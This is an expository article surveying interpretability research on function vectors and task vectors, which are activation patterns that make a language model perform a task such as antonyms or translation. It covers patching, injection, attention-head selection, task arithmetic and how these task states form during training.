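# Function vectors and task vectors: does a language model represent its task separately from its input?

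## What would it mean for a model to hold its task apart from its input?

Function vectors and task vectors are patterns of activity inside a language model that determine which task the model performs on its input. Researchers record such a pattern while a model processes examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. When they insert the pattern into the model as it processes a new prompt without examples, the model often performs the task anyway. Two papers described versions of this effect in 2023. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson) called the pattern a task vector, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues) called it a function vector. Their results raise the question of whether a language model represents its task separately from its input.

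If a prompt lists "big → small" and "early → late" and then ends with "hot →", a capable model continues with "cold". If the prompt lists "milk → lait" and "dog → chien" instead, the model continues with "chaud". The end of the prompt is identical in both cases, so the examples must have changed something inside the model before it produced its answer. Perhaps the model has one state for "hot", which is the same under both tasks, and another for the task, and combines them only when it produces the answer. Or perhaps the task changes how the model encodes the word itself, so that its representation of "hot" when it has to give the opposite has little in common with its representation when it has to translate the word into French. Both arrangements would produce the same answers, so we can't tell them apart from the output alone.

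Experiments on real models use the same design. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave models the same adjective under two instructions, one asking for its comparative and the other for its antonym. They also asked for an animal's typical colour and whether the same animal can fly. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) varies the instruction, for example from asking for a keyword's first letter to asking for its last, while keeping the content and required answer format fixed.

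### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all of this work concerns decoder-only transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, though OpenAI has not disclosed the design of its later models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a small open model that Todd and colleagues studied closely, has 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 model has 80.

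The vector for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. Each layer adds something to it:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

The feed-forward network works on each token separately, and only attention heads move information between positions. Each head reads the hidden states at the current and earlier positions, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current state (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream because it is a running total to which every component adds its output.

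A hidden state can therefore depend only on its own token and the tokens before it. If the task examples come before "hot", the hidden state at "hot" can already differ between the two tasks. But if the instruction comes after the word, the state at "hot" is exactly the same for every instruction. Because this follows trivially from the order of the prompt, the more interesting place to look is the later tokens, where the model can combine the word with the instruction.

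The additions in the formula don't by themselves show that a hidden state splits into a task part and an input part. A hidden state is always a sum of the outputs of heads and feed-forward networks, and a single head's output may depend on both the task and the input.

In-context learning is when a model infers a task from examples in the prompt and performs it, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). The examples are called demonstrations, and the new input, here "hot", is called the query.

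### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a translation model's first hidden layer carries information about the language of the input. Researchers feed the layer's activity to a probe, train the probe to classify the input as English or French, and measure how many errors remain. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable.

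In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a probe can decode information from a hidden state even if no later layer uses it, and that a powerful enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. They advise researchers to compare each probe with one trained on random labels. They also warn that low accuracy may only mean that the probe was too simple for the way the model encodes the property.

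Researchers have to change a state to find out what it does. In patching, they overwrite an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The method only traces what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the experiment cannot show where the model represents English. Patching from an Italian version of the same sentence would trace that.

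The "hot" example therefore allows two experiments. A researcher can keep the query fixed and patch from the French prompt into the antonym prompt, so any movement from "cold" towards "chaud" comes from the task. Or the researcher can keep the task fixed and patch between "hot" and "small" to trace the input.

In injection, the researcher adds a vector to a hidden state instead of replacing the state. Barez and colleagues treat a successful injection only as evidence that the vector influences the behaviour, because the vector may affect several features at once or work through a route that the model does not normally use.

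### Two things called a task vector

The term "task vector" comes from model editing. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the change in a model's weights after further training on one task. Subtracting this vector from the original weights makes the model worse at the task. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights, the share of toxic text in the model's output fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent.

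Hendel and colleagues use "task vector" to mean something else, as they note in a footnote. Their task vector is a hidden state, which they take from the last token of a prompt with demonstrations and patch into a run on another prompt. This requires no further training, does not change the weights, and affects only that run. Todd and colleagues' function vector is also a vector of activations, but they build it by summing the average outputs of a few attention heads and then inject it.

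Both senses are still in use. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) is about differences in weights, whereas Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, use the term for a direction in the space of hidden states. Only the hidden-state kind is relevant to the "hot" example. Both prompts run on the same weights, so a difference in weights cannot explain why the answers differ.

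### Portability, independence and preservation

"The model holds its task apart from its input" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own test.

A task state is portable if it induces the task when moved to a new input. The term comes from Todd and colleagues, who use it for the degree to which a function vector works in contexts unlike those that produced it. The last token of a prompt can draw on the query as well as on the demonstrations, so a fair test has to keep the original query from influencing the transplanted state. Hendel and colleagues therefore record their task vector with a dummy query, such as "Plum", in place of the one they will test. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, extended the idea of portability to programming. They recorded the outputs of selected attention heads just before a model wrote a piece of Python and transplanted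 them into a C++ context. The model then produced the same operation in C++ up to 96 percent of the time, as scored by a judge model that also gave credit for partial implementations.

Passing this test shows that the moved state is sufficient to induce the task. It doesn't show that the model needs that state in ordinary use, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither finding implies the other. In Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiments, for example, the model could still write most of the requested code when only 122 heads in its upper layers had access to the relevant part of the prompt. But it also did nearly as well as before when they blocked that access for only those 122 heads.

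Independence asks whether the hidden state is a sum of a task part and an input part. Write *h*(*t*, *x*) for the hidden state under task *t* with input *x*. The claim is that

*h*(*t*, *x*) = *m* + *a*(*t*) + *b*(*x*)

where *m* is an average over all tasks and inputs, *a* depends only on the task and *b* only on the input. If this holds, switching from the antonym task to the French task moves the hidden state by the same vector for "hot" as for "small". Whatever is left over when one subtracts one movement from the other is the interaction, the part of the state that depends on the particular combination of task and input. Yan and colleagues state the condition in almost this form for small transformers that they trained from scratch, with the current token as the input. They require the average squared error of the sum to shrink to zero as the context grows longer. In a large pretrained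 model one would expect some interaction at least, and its size alone does not settle how much it matters, since later layers may amplify a small difference into a different answer.

Preservation means that the encoding of the input survives a change of task. One could train a probe to read some property of "hot" from hidden states under the French task, such as that the word concerns temperature, and then test whether the property can still be recovered under the antonym task. Preservation is weaker if this takes a new probe trained under the antonym task, and stronger if the original probe still works, because the property is then encoded in the same way as before. There is reason to expect some failures. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, argue that without demonstrations a model encodes a query with information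 for all possible tasks, and that demonstrations work partly by removing what the current task does not need.

Studies of human perception have faced a similar problem in interpreting the P3b, a positive brain wave that appears over the parietal scalp from about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that matters to a person's task. Researchers long disputed whether the wave marks seeing the stimulus or only the stimulus's relevance. Experiments can separate the two by keeping a stimulus visible while changing whether it matters. The preservation test tries to do something similar for a model by changing the task and checking what remains of the input.

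### Why portability does not settle the other two

Most of the early evidence concerned portability and is easy to overinterpret. According to *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), function vectors, task vectors and similar methods do not by themselves distinguish a fixed task direction from a difference that depends on the input. A toy model illustrates the distinction.

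A hypothetical model reads descriptions such as "red circle" and names either the colour or the shape, depending on its task. At an early layer, the last token holds a single number for the task, 1 for colour and 0 for shape. At a later layer, it also holds an answer number, which the model copies from the description according to the task. Red and square are coded as 1, and blue and circle as 0.

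| Input | Answer number, colour task | Answer number, shape task | Colour minus shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This model passes the portability test for every pair of inputs. For example, patching the early task number from a colour run on "blue circle" into a shape run on "red square" changes the output from "square" to "red". The patched number contains no information about the blue circle.

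At the later layer, independence fails. If the state were a sum of a task part and an input part, the last column would have the same value in every row. Instead, a change of task raises the answer number for one input, lowers it for another and leaves two unchanged. Preservation fails as well. Under the colour task, "red square" and "red circle" produce identical later states, so no probe of any kind could recover the shape from the last token. (The shape is still available at the token for "circle" or "square", which is why a claim about preservation has to name a position as well as a layer.)

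With a small change, the model passes one of the two failed tests. Suppose the later state holds the task number and both attributes, with the attribute the task asks for always first. No information is lost, and a new probe can read both colour and shape under either task, so the encoding survives in the weaker sense. It still fails in the stronger sense because the state is not a sum. The two attributes swap places when the task changes, so a probe that learned to read colour from the first place under the colour task will read shape there under the shape task.

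The reverse cannot happen if independence holds exactly. When the state is a sum of a task part and an input part, the difference between the states for "red circle" and "blue circle" is *b*(red circle) − *b*(blue circle), which does not depend on the task. Anything that separates the two inputs under one task therefore separates them in the same way under the other. Exact independence still would not guarantee portability, because later layers might not use the task part.

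## How is a task turned into a vector, and what does the vector do?

The two papers from 2023 produce the same effect with different methods. Hendel and colleagues patch a whole hidden state, while Todd and colleagues inject a sum of attention head outputs. Researchers have since asked whether models depend on the same heads in ordinary use, how task states form during training, and whether the vector can be extracted with less compute.

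### Copying a whole hidden state

Hendel and colleagues start from an analogy with statistics. Fitting a straight line to data turns the data into two numbers, a slope and an intercept, and anyone who has those numbers can make predictions without the data. They asked whether in-context learning works in the same way, so that

*T*([*S*, *x*]) = *f*(*x*; *A*(*S*))

Here *T* is the transformer, *S* the demonstrations and *x* the query. *A* turns the demonstrations into a vector *θ* without using the query, and *f* applies *θ* to the query without using the demonstrations. A transformer could instead answer the query without ever forming a summary of the task. Its last token can attend to both the demonstrations and the query at every layer, so the model could, for example, look for the demonstration most similar to the query.

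Their prompts looked like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and they took *θ* from the last arrow after the first *L* layers. They replaced "Corn" with the dummy query when recording *θ*, so that *θ* wouldn't carry information about "Corn". They then ran the model on "Corn →" without the demonstrations and patched *θ* into the arrow at layer *L*, so the remaining layers, which compute *f*, received only the query and *θ*. They also tried keeping the real query in the first prompt and blocking attention to it, but this worked poorly.

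"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested seven models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks, such as finding the next letter of the alphabet, translating single words, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. Every answer was a single token. The paper used separate examples to choose the layer *L*, and an intermediate layer worked best in every model. With the patched vector, the models kept about 80 to 90 percent of their normal in-context accuracy. Without the vector, accuracy on the same short prompts was 10 to 20 percent.

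The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. GPT-J found the next letter every time with the vector, but only 86 percent of the time with demonstrations. It converted letters to lower case correctly 46 percent of the time with the vector and 100 percent with demonstrations. Pythia 2.8B, another open model, translated from Spanish to English almost as accurately with the vector (76 percent) as with demonstrations (82 percent). From English to Spanish, its accuracy was only 26 percent with the vector, compared with 76 percent with demonstrations. On some tasks the vector could add little. LLaMA 30B, for example, picked the first item of a list 96 percent of the time with neither demonstrations nor a vector.

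If *θ* represents the task, it should depend little on the demonstrations and dummy query that produced it. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying both. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, although they were not identical.

In ordinary use, the later layers have access to the demonstrations and could use them instead of the state at the last token. All of these tests removed that access, so the researchers also ran a test that left one task's demonstrations in the prompt while patching in another task's vector.

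| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the patched vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, without patching | Accuracy on the patched task, with patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the model still gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time after reading a series of pairs like "go → went". This is good evidence that the later layers mostly use the state at the last token rather than going back to the demonstrations. The results in the other two rows are weaker, and Hendel and colleagues think the conflicting demonstrations may have lowered those scores.

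"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" acknowledges that it tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, and that harder tasks may need more than one vector. It also doesn't explain how the model forms the task vector *θ* or how the later layers use it.

### Building a vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues first tried a similar method. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added this average to GPT-J's hidden state at layer 12 while it processed a word without demonstrations. GPT-J then gave the word's antonym 24.3 percent of the time. But much of a hidden state may be unrelated to the task. Because only attention heads move information between tokens, the researchers looked for the heads that carry information about the task to the last token.

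They first recorded what each head adds to the last token's hidden state, and averaged it over prompts for one task. For head *j* and task *t*,

*ā*(*j*, *t*) = average output of *j* over prompts that demonstrate *t*

Each task had 100 prompts, each with ten demonstrations and a different query. Averaging over these prompts keeps what they have in common, including the task, and reduces the influence of the individual queries.

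Then they broke the prompts. They shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that a prompt might pair "big" with "late" and "early" with "small". A shuffled prompt *p* keeps the words and the layout but no longer shows a consistent rule, and the model becomes less likely to answer the query correctly. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt again, this time replacing the output of a single head with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much this helped:

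effect of *j* on *p* = P(correct answer, with the output of *j* replaced by *ā*(*j*, *t*)) − P(correct answer)

They call this the causal indirect effect. Suppose a model gives "cold" a probability of 0.10 after a shuffled prompt, and 0.14 when one head's output is replaced with its average over antonym prompts. That head's effect on that prompt is 0.04. They measured this effect for all 448 heads in GPT-J, using 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, and ranked the heads by their average effect. The highest average was only about 0.05, so no single head could restore the task.

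Finally, they summed the averages of the highest-ranking heads:

*v*(*t*) = sum of *ā*(*j*, *t*) over the selected heads

The function vector is built from the outputs of ten attention heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. Within each model, the same heads are used for every task, so the antonym vector and the French vector differ only in what those heads output. In GPT-J, most of these heads are in the early-middle layers, and they attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations.

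To use the vector, they add it to the last token's hidden state at one layer, about a third of the way through the model:

*h*′ = *h* + *v*(*t*)

The selected heads come from several layers, but every head adds its output to the same running total, so it makes sense to sum their average outputs and inject the result once. Adding each head's average output at its own layer instead usually gave about the same peak accuracy.

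### How well the function vector works

The main test covered six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Query only | Query after shuffled demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 39.1 |
| GPT-J with averaged hidden state | 9.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-J with function vector | 57.5 | 90.8 |
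| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B with function vector | 83.8 | 96.5 |

Todd and colleagues included only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5 percent means that the vector recovered a little over half of what GPT-J could do with demonstrations. The results were similar without this filter. The function vector also did far better than the averaged hidden state when the prompt contained only the query, which suggests that selecting heads removes information that interferes.

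On 34 further tasks, accuracy without demonstrations was 46.1 percent for GPT-J and 74.2 percent for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on finding synonyms, judging the sentiment of a film review or naming an athlete's sport.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences that don't resemble a list of examples. For instance, the researchers gave GPT-J sentences that stop just before naming a synonym for some word. GPT-J completed them with the word's antonym 2.4 percent of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7 percent of the time with it, even though the wording called for a synonym. With the country-capital vector, GPT-J continued a sentence about visiting Thailand with Bangkok instead of the island of Koh Samui.

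The success rate depended on the format of the sentence, and other researchers have since studied this dependence in more detail. The French vector produced the right translation 51.2 percent of the time after 'The word "x", means' but 19.0 percent of the time after "When I think of x, I usually". Sometimes the model translated the word and then continued in French. The demonstrations had shown only single words, so the vector seems to encode something broader than single-word translation.

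### Does the vector just promote certain words?

Some of these results may arise because a vector simply makes certain words more likely, whatever the query is. The country-capital vector, for example, may just favour the names of capitals. Todd and colleagues checked which words GPT-J's vectors favour by decoding them, which means passing each vector directly through the model's output layer as if it were a final hidden state. The country-capital vector decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the past-tense vector to verbs such as "received" and "changed". The antonym vector decodes to "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which suggest the idea of an opposite, while the French vector decodes only to meaningless fragments.

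Hendel and colleagues also decoded their task vectors into tokens. In LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens for the French-to-English translation vector included "English" and "translate", although neither word was in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the vector for the same task gave little except single letters and common short words, so a vector can work even when its decoded tokens don't indicate the task.

To test whether promoting certain words is enough to explain a function vector's effect, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decode to nearly identical probabilities for the top 100 tokens, and injected these instead. Accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2 percent to 4.8 percent. Accuracy on capitals fell less, from 83.2 percent to 58.1 percent, so promoting the right words may explain a good part of the vector's effect on that task.

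They also built vectors that match the original's token probabilities across all 50,000 or so tokens. These recovered most of the accuracy on antonyms (39.6 percent) but did worse on capitals (29.0 percent). This result is harder to interpret because a hidden state in GPT-J has only 4,096 numbers, so an exact match on 50,000 probabilities would fix the vector's direction almost completely. The vectors should therefore recover some accuracy even if the important information has nothing to do with the favoured words.

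Measuring which words gain probability when the vector is in place is a more direct check. When the query was South Africa, the country-capital vector raised the log-probability of the first piece of "Pretoria" by 4.7. It raised "London" by only 1.3, even though "London" is one of the words the vector itself decodes to. The first pieces of "Johannesburg" and "Durban" also rose by at least 4.0. The vector is an average over prompts about many countries, so it cannot contain a separate set of cities for each one. The model must have combined the vector with information it already had about South Africa. The combination was not very precise, since Pretoria gained only slightly more than cities that are not capitals.

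Antonyms give a neat argument against another simple explanation, in which the vector is a fixed step from one word's representation to another's. If adding *v* to "big" gave "small", adding *v* to "small" would have to give "big" again:

big + *v* = small and small + *v* = big, so 2*v* = 0

A single antonym vector turns "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". No fixed step from one word's representation to the other's could do both unless it were zero, which would make the two words the same. The same is true of sequences that run in a circle. With a vector for "next item", GPT-J answered "Sunday" with "Monday" and "z" with "a". Without the vector, it repeated the query.

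Adding the vector has the strongest effect in the early and middle layers, and the effect falls sharply about two-thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B, the fall comes after layer 48 of 80. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers rather than performing the task itself. A vector that pushed directly towards certain words should work as well when added late as when added early, because the residual stream carries whatever is added to it forward to the output. By the last third of the model, the layers that could respond to the vector have already run. The drop in effect does not identify which components respond.

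Injection adds the same vector for every query, so at the layer where it is added, the task is a separate term in a sum. But the experimenter created that sum, so a successful injection doesn't show whether the model's own states also contain the task as a separate term.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it might be possible to make a new task by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy means repeating the first item (Italy), First-Capital means giving its capital (Rome), and Last-Copy means repeating the last item (France). They used these to make a vector for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last country:

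Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

The reasoning is that each task has two parts, choosing an item and doing something with it. If the vector for a task is the sum of a vector for each part, the equation becomes

(last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) = last + capital

Each cell in the table gives a model's accuracy on such tasks, first with ten demonstrations, then with a function vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task, and then with the vector made by arithmetic.

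| Task on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.32 / 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.91 / 0.94 |
| Product to company | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.34 / 0.34 |
| Present to past tense | 0.89 / 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.96 / 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Antonym | 0.25 / 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
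| English to French | 0.45 / 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.75 / 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.13 / 0.17 |

In the best case, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60 percent of the time with the arithmetic vector, nearly twice as often as with ten demonstrations of the same task. The researchers suggest that choosing a word from the context and transforming it may depend on separate mechanisms, which the two parts of the vector trigger.

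The arithmetic vector scores low for French in Llama 2 70B, but the directly extracted vector hardly works there either, so the low score is little evidence against the arithmetic. For capitals in Llama 2 13B, by contrast, the direct vector reaches 0.73 and the arithmetic vector only 0.37, so the two parts evidently do not combine by addition there. In Llama 2 70B, the arithmetic vector scores close to or slightly above the direct one in every row. The larger model may represent the parts of these tasks more separately, but the evidence comes from a single model and a handful of similar tasks.

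Even where the arithmetic succeeds, it combines two parts of a task. The equation has no term for the country, so it doesn't test whether the task and the input combine by addition.

### Does the model need these heads?

Injection experiments cannot show that a model uses the selected heads when it has real demonstrations to learn from. There was also a rival explanation, since earlier researchers had credited in-context learning mainly to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head attends to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next word. The heads that Todd and colleagues selected also attend to earlier answers, and three of the ten in GPT-J behave like induction heads on repeated random text.

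Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on how strongly it attends to the right token in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score, which is Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect. The top 2 percent of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. The scores were still correlated. In most models, the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

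They then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over many tasks, which removes whatever is specific to the current task or query. They ranked the heads on 26 tasks and measured the drop in accuracy on 19 others. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, and the gap was wider in larger models.

Disabling induction heads also did some harm, but the harm depended on heads that scored highly on both measures. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did no more harm than disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still did serious damage even when they left the top induction heads intact.

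The disagreement with earlier research came partly from different definitions of in-context learning. Some earlier studies measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Both kinds of head help a model use its context, but function-vector heads matter much more for inferring a task from a few examples.

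This evidence complements the injection experiments because it concerns the model's ordinary operation. But it applies to the heads rather than the vector. Disabling a head removes everything it carries, including anything specific to the query, while the function vector contains only the head's average output for the task.

### How task states form during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the two kinds of head through the training of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined. They never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. Accuracy on tasks with demonstrations began to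 rise around when induction heads appeared, so these heads may have contributed more early in training than they do in the finished model.

Smaller models make it easier to study why a model would form separate task states. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a 12-layer transformer to predict numbers from lists of 16 inputs. Only four of the inputs mattered in each problem, and those four were always one of four possible groups. A model that recognises the group can ignore the other 12 inputs, which makes the problem much easier.

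Early in training, the hidden states for all four groups overlapped, and the model's errors resembled those of a method that considers all 16 inputs. Then the states for one group separated from the rest, and the model began to use the easier method on that group. By the end, all four had separated and the model used the easier method for each. At this point, patching in the average state of a different group made the predictions much worse. The model had learned to distinguish the tasks at the same time as it learned to treat them differently. In pretrained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, Han and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when the task could be decoded more reliably from the hidden states.

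But a model doesn't always form distinct states for distinct tasks. Han and colleagues trained another transformer on a mixture of four types of regression problem. It learned three of them well, but its hidden states for those three overlapped heavily. Removing heads one at a time suggested that the model used mostly the same heads for all three. If one procedure solves several tasks, the model may not represent them separately.

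Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found that small transformers trained from scratch often have only weak task vectors, which also contain information about the query. In one three-layer model, predictions from an extracted vector had an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. The vector therefore contained information about the task, but the model was more accurate when it could see the demonstrations. Deeper models tended to have less distinct vectors, perhaps because the task information was spread over several layers. When the researchers put an extra token between each input and its answer, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, they found no task vector.

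Yang and colleagues strengthened the vectors by adding a training penalty for errors the model makes when it has only the extracted vector and a new input. With this penalty, predictions from the vector became about as good as predictions from many demonstrations. A transformer can therefore learn to store a task in one transferable state, but it can also perform in-context learning without storing the task there completely. Large language models seem to store more of the task this way than Yang and colleagues' small models did under normal training.

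### Extracting the vector as a deviation from an average

Todd and colleagues' search takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate run for every head on every shuffled prompt. Their vector also includes output that the selected heads would produce on almost any text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) addresses both problems by comparing each head with its own average behaviour.

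Their demonstrations look like "hot: cold", so every prompt ends in a colon. From a large sample of ordinary text, they work out how much attention a head pays on average from a colon to each word in the vocabulary, and what it typically reads from that word. Together these give the output one would expect from the head at a colon. They subtract it from the head's average output on the task:

*r*(*j*, *t*) = *ā*(*j*, *t*) − expected output of *j* at a colon

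They select the heads with the longest *r* and inject the sum of these deviations. This takes only one run per demonstration prompt and no shuffled prompts.

The method has two parts, choosing the heads and constructing the vector. Adler and colleagues tested all four combinations of their own and Todd and colleagues' versions of these parts. The table gives Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on queries without demonstrations.

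| Task | Heads chosen by causal effect, raw averages | Heads chosen by causal effect, deviations | Heads chosen by deviation, raw averages | Heads chosen by deviation, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
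| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Subtracting the expected output helped or made no difference on every task when the heads came from the causal search, but it didn't help when they came from the method that takes less compute. Neither method was better overall. The one that takes less compute failed completely on capitals and currencies, so a head whose output is unusual on a task cannot always induce that task. The causal search did badly on French. In GPT-J the two methods chose more similar heads, and the full procedures performed about equally well on every task that Adler and colleagues tried.

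In Gemma, the two sets of ten heads shared only two or three members, and the method that needs less compute chose heads from earlier layers. Both sets could still induce the antonym task most of the time. Speaking of *the* function vector for a task is therefore misleading, because different groups of heads carry enough information to induce the same task, and the vector a researcher finds depends partly on the extraction method.

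Adler and colleagues also tried GPT-2 small, a much weaker model than those in Todd and colleagues' study. With the deviation vector for capitals, the model answered all 120 test queries with a capital city, but almost never the right one. The vector's effect extended to capitals that were not in the demonstrations. When the researchers decoded the contribution of the most effective head, capitals that appeared nowhere in their data had a median rank of 34 in the vocabulary, against about 21,000 for unrelated words. On tasks like this one, GPT-2 answered 73 percent of prompts correctly when given five demonstrations, so in this model the vector transfers only part of what demonstrations provide. It determines the kind of answer but does not get the model to find the right one for the query.

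## Does the same task give the same vector however it is presented?

A prompt can set the antonym task with a list of examples, a written instruction or a multiple-choice quiz, in English or French. If a function vector represents only the task, all of these prompts should produce the same vector, or at least vectors with the same effect.

Researchers often compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They also compare which attention heads the vectors come from. Neither comparison shows how a vector affects the model's output, so the more informative experiments take a vector from one kind of prompt and inject it into the model as it processes another kind.

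### Instructions and demonstrations

We can prompt a model to name a country's capital by listing other countries with their capitals or by giving the instruction "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether these two prompts produce the same function vector.

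Todd and colleagues shuffle the answers among a prompt's demonstrations, then find the important heads by testing which ones help the model recover the correct answer. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues used three methods to replace it with text that gives no information about the task but has similar length and probability under the model.

| Replacement text | Example, in place of "Create an opposing term" |
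|---|---|
| Random tokens, each about as probable as the original | "Success bearings line example" |
| Wikipedia text | "In normal gas exchange" |
| An instruction for another task | "Provide the plural version" |

An instruction for another task already indicates that there is a task, so an attention head can score well only by supplying the right one. Random tokens and Wikipedia text don't mention a task, so a head might also score well by conveying that there is one. The top heads were similar enough across the three kinds of prompt that the researchers averaged the scores.

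The rest of the procedure follows Todd and colleagues. Llama 3.1 405B wrote instructions for about 50 tasks after seeing examples of each, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task and model. They recorded the heads' outputs at the last token of the prompt, after the query, and built each vector from the 20 heads with the largest effects. (Other researchers take hidden states from the end of the instruction itself, before the query appears.)

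In the best models, injecting this vector into prompts that contained only a query raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. Given the written instructions instead, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B answered 83 and 85 percent of queries correctly. The vector therefore transfers much of the task, but not all.

These vectors worked better in models that had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and match human preferences. In OLMo 2, the vectors improved after training on example responses and again after training on preferences. Davidson and colleagues then injected vectors from post-trained models into the corresponding base models. This raised accuracy substantially in three base models, but not in the Llama 3.2 ones. Some base models can apparently use a task state that they don't form well from an instruction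 on their own.

The top attention heads for instructions mostly differed from those for demonstrations. Of the 20 top heads for each, seven were the same in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average in models of this size, so the instruction and demonstration heads are related.

### Are the instruction heads more general?

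Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors. They took the heads that matter for instructions and summed those heads' average outputs on demonstrations, then did the reverse. Both worked less well than the ordinary vectors. Instruction heads with demonstration outputs did better than demonstration heads with instruction outputs, except in base models tested on prompts with shuffled demonstrations.

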